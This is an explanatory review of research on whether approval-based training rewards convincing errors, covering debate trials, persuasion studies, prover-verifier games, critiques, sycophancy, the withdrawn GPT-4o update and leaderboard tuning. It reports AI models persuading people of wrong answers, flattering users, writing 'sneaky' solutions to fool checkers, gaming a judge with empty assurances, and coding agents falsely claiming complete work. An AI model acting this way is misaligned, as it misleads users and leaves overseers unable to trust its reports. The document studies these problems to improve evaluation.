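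The 21 judges, whom the researchers had screened for consistency and careful explanations, chose the right option 78% of the time with one adviser and 88% with two. People who saw only the question and the options were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions.

The researchers read every case in which a judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the errors with a lone adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong option and the judge failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. Judges erred in 22% of these sessions, and about half of the advisers were defending a wrong option, so the false positive rate must have been at least a third. In debates, where a wrong option always had a defender, judges chose it 12% of the time.

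To make the models more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a second model that had not seen the story chose among up to 32 versions of each argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a more persuasive lone adviser made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

Selection helped lone advisers more when they were defending wrong answers. The researchers suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates, selection made both sides more persuasive, but the side with the right answer gained more, probably because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

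There is less evidence that this pattern holds for people. Khan and colleagues repeated the human trial with two models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo. These models persuaded people less as lone advisers, and people judged less accurately when the models debated. Both results fit the pattern, but the trials also used different questions and different underlying models, so the amount of selection was not the only difference.

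### What checked quotations add

Khan and colleagues also tested the effects of quotations and free argument separately, using AI judges. The judges were less accurate when the models could argue but not quote, because a model defending the wrong option could lie more easily. They were most accurate when the models could only quote, so adding free argument helped the wrong side. The study did not repeat this comparison with human judges, although 81% of those who filled in a questionnaire reported relying mostly on quotations.

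Checking quotations would have exposed the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but not the genuine, irrelevant quotation about open access. Lone advisers in Khan and colleagues' trial similarly misled people by quoting accurately and leaving out the passages that contradicted them. An opponent can supply those passages, but in two-thirds of the debates that people judged wrongly, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

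Debate has a weaker record when there is no hidden text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They designed the trial so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

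The judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer, and guessing could easily produce that many. The trial therefore shows that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs, but it gives little evidence that people could then tell which side was right.

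*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single adviser. Hearing from the adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

AI judges did not reliably benefit in the same way. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance. Tests on AI judges are therefore a poor guide to whether an aid will help people.

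### Political persuasion and factual accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger trials with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them talked with a model that tried to change their mind on a political issue, and they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. An AI system with web search then rated the accuracy of the models' factual claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

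One part of the study closely resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, a Llama 3.1 model proposed at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. With new participants, this selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, although nothing in the reward favoured false claims.

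Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had the opposite effect on accuracy. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, but the models did not become significantly more persuasive.

Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. A prompt that told them to argue with facts and evidence worked better than seven others, including one that relied on storytelling. It also reduced the share of claims rated accurate for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 78% under other prompts to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

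The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with a larger number of inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. This differs from Wen and colleagues' reading task, where evaluators cited invented evidence as their reason for accepting an answer.

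The trial can't provide a false positive rate, because people gave opinions on policy and did not judge whether an answer was right. It is relevant because the reward came from real people's reactions and the reward model received the whole conversation, so missing text cannot explain the loss of accuracy. But the reward model alone lowered accuracy by only about two points.

### Training a model to convince a checker

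Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimized ones.

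The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker, trained on known answers to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced the checker. After each round, the researchers trained a new checker on data that included solutions from earlier rounds, so a trick that had worked on one checker was likely to fail on the next.

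The table illustrates the reward with invented scores. The researchers subtracted the average score for the same problem and role from each solution's score, so a positive number means the solution was more convincing than average.

| Solution | Checker's score, relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
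| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful writer gets no reward for a right answer that the checker finds unconvincing, and its penalty for a mistake is larger when the mistake is more convincing. Ordinary approval training, by contrast, gives full reward to convincing mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected about 16,000 judgments. Half of the solutions were right, so people could not score better simply because the model was making fewer mistakes. Over the rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions, while the model kept about half of the performance improvement from training for correctness alone.

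The sneaky solutions became subtler over successive rounds. One problem gives Aliya's age as 3, makes Shawna three times as old as Aliya, and makes Shawna's father five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied by five both times and got 75, without an arithmetic error. People judged sneaky solutions less accurately from round to round. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers consider it potentially flawed because fatigue or practice could have affected the trend.

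Training to convince a checker can therefore make answers easier for people to check, if the reward also depends on correctness and the checker keeps learning from its mistakes. The easiest way to convince such a checker is to set out correct steps clearly, and this also helps a hurried person. When the researchers rewarded the writer only for convincing the checker, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, people's accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds. This comparison comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that approval alone doesn't help, and it shows no sign of harm.

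The method needs known answers, at least during training, and a checker of suitable size. Training became unstable when the checker was 10,000 times smaller than the writer, and the solutions were hard to read when the two were of equal size. The human results also combine both kinds of mistake in one accuracy figure, so the drop in the false positive rate cannot be determined from them. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes training one model purely for correctness and a second to rewrite its solutions in an easily checked form, so that making solutions clearer need not make them less accurate.

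### Critiques and their false alarms

Evaluators can also get help from a model that points out possible errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw up to eight model-written critiques.

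The person who wrote each misleading summary judged which of the evaluators' objections were valid. The valid share barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it), but evaluators raised more objections with help. By these figures, invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to programming. The researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then used RLHF to train a model called CriticGPT to find such bugs. CriticGPT caught more of them than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did.

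Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could edit or delete them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than those of contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have led some contractors to give lower ratings.

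The tests with hidden flaws and inserted bugs show that critiques help people notice errors. Because every answer had a known flaw, the tests don't show how often a false alarm would make someone reject a sound answer. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether catching more errors would lead to a better policy after RLHF, because that would have required a costly separate training run.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

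Recent trials have examined the explanations that chatbots routinely attach to their answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates difficult math, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The false positive rates below are derived from the accuracy figures in the paper.

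| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and argument in its favour | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

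The argument in favour alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only showing the arguments for and against together clearly made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between any two of these false positive rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

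Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer, so the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. These explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers even more.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides stronger evidence of harm. Participants checked the factual accuracy of sentences that an AI system was unsure about. When the system's verdict was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help. Showing them two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

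In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), model suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy did not change significantly on questions the model had answered wrongly, though people adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time. Links to sources may work better. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

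An opposing argument backed by checked quotations is the aid with the best evidence for lowering false positives. Critiques help people find more errors but also lead to more false alarms. A lone adviser or a one-sided explanation mostly makes people more willing to agree, and in the COVID-19 trial it made them more confident even when they were wrong. Developers who want more reliable human judgments for RLHF should therefore show evaluators the case against an answer as well as the case for it.

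## Evidence from preference data and released models

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that researchers built to look for the effect. Real preference data can show whether people favour convincing errors in ordinary rating work. Released models can show whether such errors reach users, but developers change many things between models, so tracing the errors to RLHF is much harder.

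### Persuasive falsehoods and confident tone

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compiled 266 misconceptions and prompted a model to agree with each one convincingly. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. They then tested whether the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 ranked this answer above a true one.

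The falsehood won 95% of the time against a true answer that contradicted the user without giving reasons, but it usually lost to true answers that explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still won 45% of the time against these explained corrections. Crowd workers, who compared the falsehoods only with explained corrections, also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

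The crowd workers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the falsehoods they preferred were convincing errors, not just answers that agreed with their beliefs. But the researchers had asked for persuasive falsehoods and picked the best of thousands, so the experiment can't show how often raters see such answers in ordinary work.

The study also had the preference model choose from 4,096 answers written by the model that was agreeing with misconceptions. It still picked a false answer for about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have done so for about a quarter. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model picked a false answer when a true one was available.

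Results with an ordinary model were mixed. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they said they liked. It already did both before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

An assertive tone can also make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more when the tone was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with the normal tone, although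 the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

A general impression of quality also seems to affect judgments of fact. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different one, raters marked the answer down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, though its facts did not depend on the question. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but this doesn't establish which influenced the other. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. The two models differ in size and many other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence about RLHF.

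### How strong the preference is in real data

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled the answers on 23 features, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

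But agreeing with the user is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how much an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader was applied to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Going by the reported figures, when the answers differed, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

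Those averages hide large differences. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that annotators like agreement and models learn to flatter. The Chatbot Arena result is still concerning because one of Wen and colleagues' rewards was based on this kind of data. However, agreeableness may not explain the whole margin, since the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and differ in other ways too.

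Citations more closely resemble the invented and irrelevant evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading task. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search tools preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, users comparing answers about scientific literature preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot that mismatch in the answer itself, but they usually have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. The results from the first two platforms may differ because of how much their users knew or how carefully they checked, but neither comparison tested this.

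### How stable raters' verdicts are

In *choice blindness* experiments, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people who were comparing AI answers. They had to justify each choice, but in four trials per person the page first swapped in the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

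The experiment weakens the evidence from written justifications, because people can apparently give plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. Wen and colleagues relied on evaluators' stated reasons to explain why wrong answers had persuaded them. In normal annotation, however, nobody swaps the answers and the first choice enters the training data, so the experiment does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, or even that the first choices were careless.

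Wu also found that participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and annotators. To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu reversed some of them at random before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy by just 0.9 points, which a developer would hardly notice. With half of the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, but the model's scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. Reversing 30% of labels did far more damage when Wu chose the pairs whose answers were closest in score than when the pairs were chosen at random. Careful raters would probably also make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

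Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether ratings reflect real preferences. People often answer survey questions on which they have no settled opinion. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Excluding any group would tip some close votes, but the researchers report that the inconsistency leaned systematically in one direction. The finding applies mainly to questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Questions with a right answer raise a different problem, because a rater can consistently and sincerely prefer the wrong one.

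### Earlier and later models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information, such as reordering a list. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which covers refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

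Later models, which were larger or trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so users could not count on a model to decline the questions it was likely to get wrong.

This can also increase the number of convincing errors, even if wrong answers do not become more persuasive. Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 30 wrong, while a newer one answers 50 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. If people accept 40% of wrong answers from either model, the false positive rate is unchanged, but the number of accepted errors rises from 12 to 18, although the newer model is much more accurate.

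Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams came close to being safe from this mistake, and both are simple to verify. The published results relate these mistakes to question difficulty. They do not compare the same people's mistakes before and after a model went through RLHF, so they cannot show that training made errors harder to catch.

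The differences between the models can't isolate RLHF either:

- Across the GPT family, model size, training data and methods changed together, and OpenAI did not disclose many of the details. Two of the intermediate models learned from human demonstrations and highly rated answers without reinforcement learning.
- The BLOOM family has six exact pairs of models before and after instruction training, but that training used a mixture of tasks and no RLHF. The family still showed the general pattern, so RLHF is not necessary for it.
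- Only three pairs, all from Llama 2, compare a base model with an RLHF version, and Meta had also given the latter supervised safety training.

Base models often "avoid" a question by continuing with unrelated text. Any training that teaches a model to answer questions will reduce this avoidance and replace some of it with wrong answers.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made a cleaner comparison by testing four base models, with up to seven billion parameters, after each stage of RLHF on Anthropic's data. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%. Most of the drop came from the first stage, in which the models imitated answers that people had preferred, rather than from the later optimization. Human feedback may still be partly responsible, because it had selected those answers, but a difference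 between a base model and its finished version cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra wrong answers were convincing.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

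The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data. It also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the signal Williams and colleagues had simulated the year before. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

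The checks before release largely failed to catch the problem. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so OpenAI was relying on signs of user approval to check a model partly trained on user approval.

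It is well documented that OpenAI added user ratings to the reward, that approval looked good before release, and that the company then withdrew the model as harmful. The claim that the ratings contributed rests on OpenAI's own early, cautiously worded assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without them. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. OpenAI also gave no figures on correctness, so the episode is evidence that approval can reward bad answers, but not that wrong answers became harder to recognise.

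### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, turns users' votes into a public ranking of models, which gives developers a reason to optimize for votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (quoted in Simon Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025). LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons users had voted on. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the model's answers on LMArena as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

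*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score selects for approval even without training on any votes. The paper also estimates that access to a limited amount of Arena data can more than double a model's performance on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. It concludes that models are overfitting to the leaderboard instead of improving in general.

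These sources therefore document that Meta tuned a model for votes. It is conjecture that the tuning made the model's wrong answers more convincing, because none of the sources compares the accuracy of the experimental version with that of the ordinary one. Longer, better-formatted answers can also be better answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed arena, points out that earlier work which adjusted rankings for style could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

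### Agents that overstate their work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by reading files and running programs. Its user often sees only the final report, much like Lang and colleagues' evaluator, who reads an incomplete log. Unlike an essay, the report describes events the computer has recorded, so researchers can check it against the record.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and state how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to process. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The table shows how the runs ended for some of the models.

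| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not disclose the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either hid the gap or denied it. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. An AI judge sorted the reports into categories, but the record of which files had reached the agent came directly from the logs.

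Reports from everyday use have the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had made sure that a database's tables would exist, but its code was discarding every instruction to create them. The user discovered this only when the same errors came back.

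Developers now track this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

The errors also tend to overstate what the agent did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Random errors would sometimes understate the agent's work. The pattern fits training that rewards apparent success, but an agent that rarely checks its work and assumes it succeeded would produce it too. None of these three studies varied the training, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

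A related case that Yang and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learned to simulate the results that an agent's tools would return, and an AI judge scored its predictions. The model began inserting assurances of success into the results, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The reward and the change in behaviour are both documented, although the model was a simulator and not an agent reporting to a user. Not every judge rewards empty assurances, however. In a test that Yang and colleagues also cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

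### What checkable tasks leave to approval

When a program checks an answer during training, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment, the evaluator's blind spots don't affect the reward for that answer. As developers rely more on tasks that a program can check, results from models trained purely on approval become a poorer guide to how models behave in mathematics and programming.

But a test suite can establish only that a program works on certain inputs. It doesn't check the message in which the agent describes what it did. Yang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and claims of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. If the message isn't scored, overstating the work doesn't lower the agent's reward. If an AI judge scores it without consulting the logs, overstating may raise the reward. Comparing reports with logs would partly solve this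 problem. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does so and distinguished faithful from unfaithful reports with a score of 93% (macro-F1, which weighs both kinds equally), about 13 points better than asking the same model to look for false claims. They have not yet used it as a training reward.

Approval also remains part of the reward for work that has no answer key, such as advice, explanations and tone. OpenAI said in 2025 that its rewards consider factors including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its rules and liked by users, but it did not give their weights. Anthropic still had crowd workers choosing preferred answers in July 2026. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to take over for long tasks.

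An AI judge's instructions can affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge score answers for qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on the scores. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same qualities. The researchers had searched for qualities likely to have this effect. When they picked qualities at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others made it less so.
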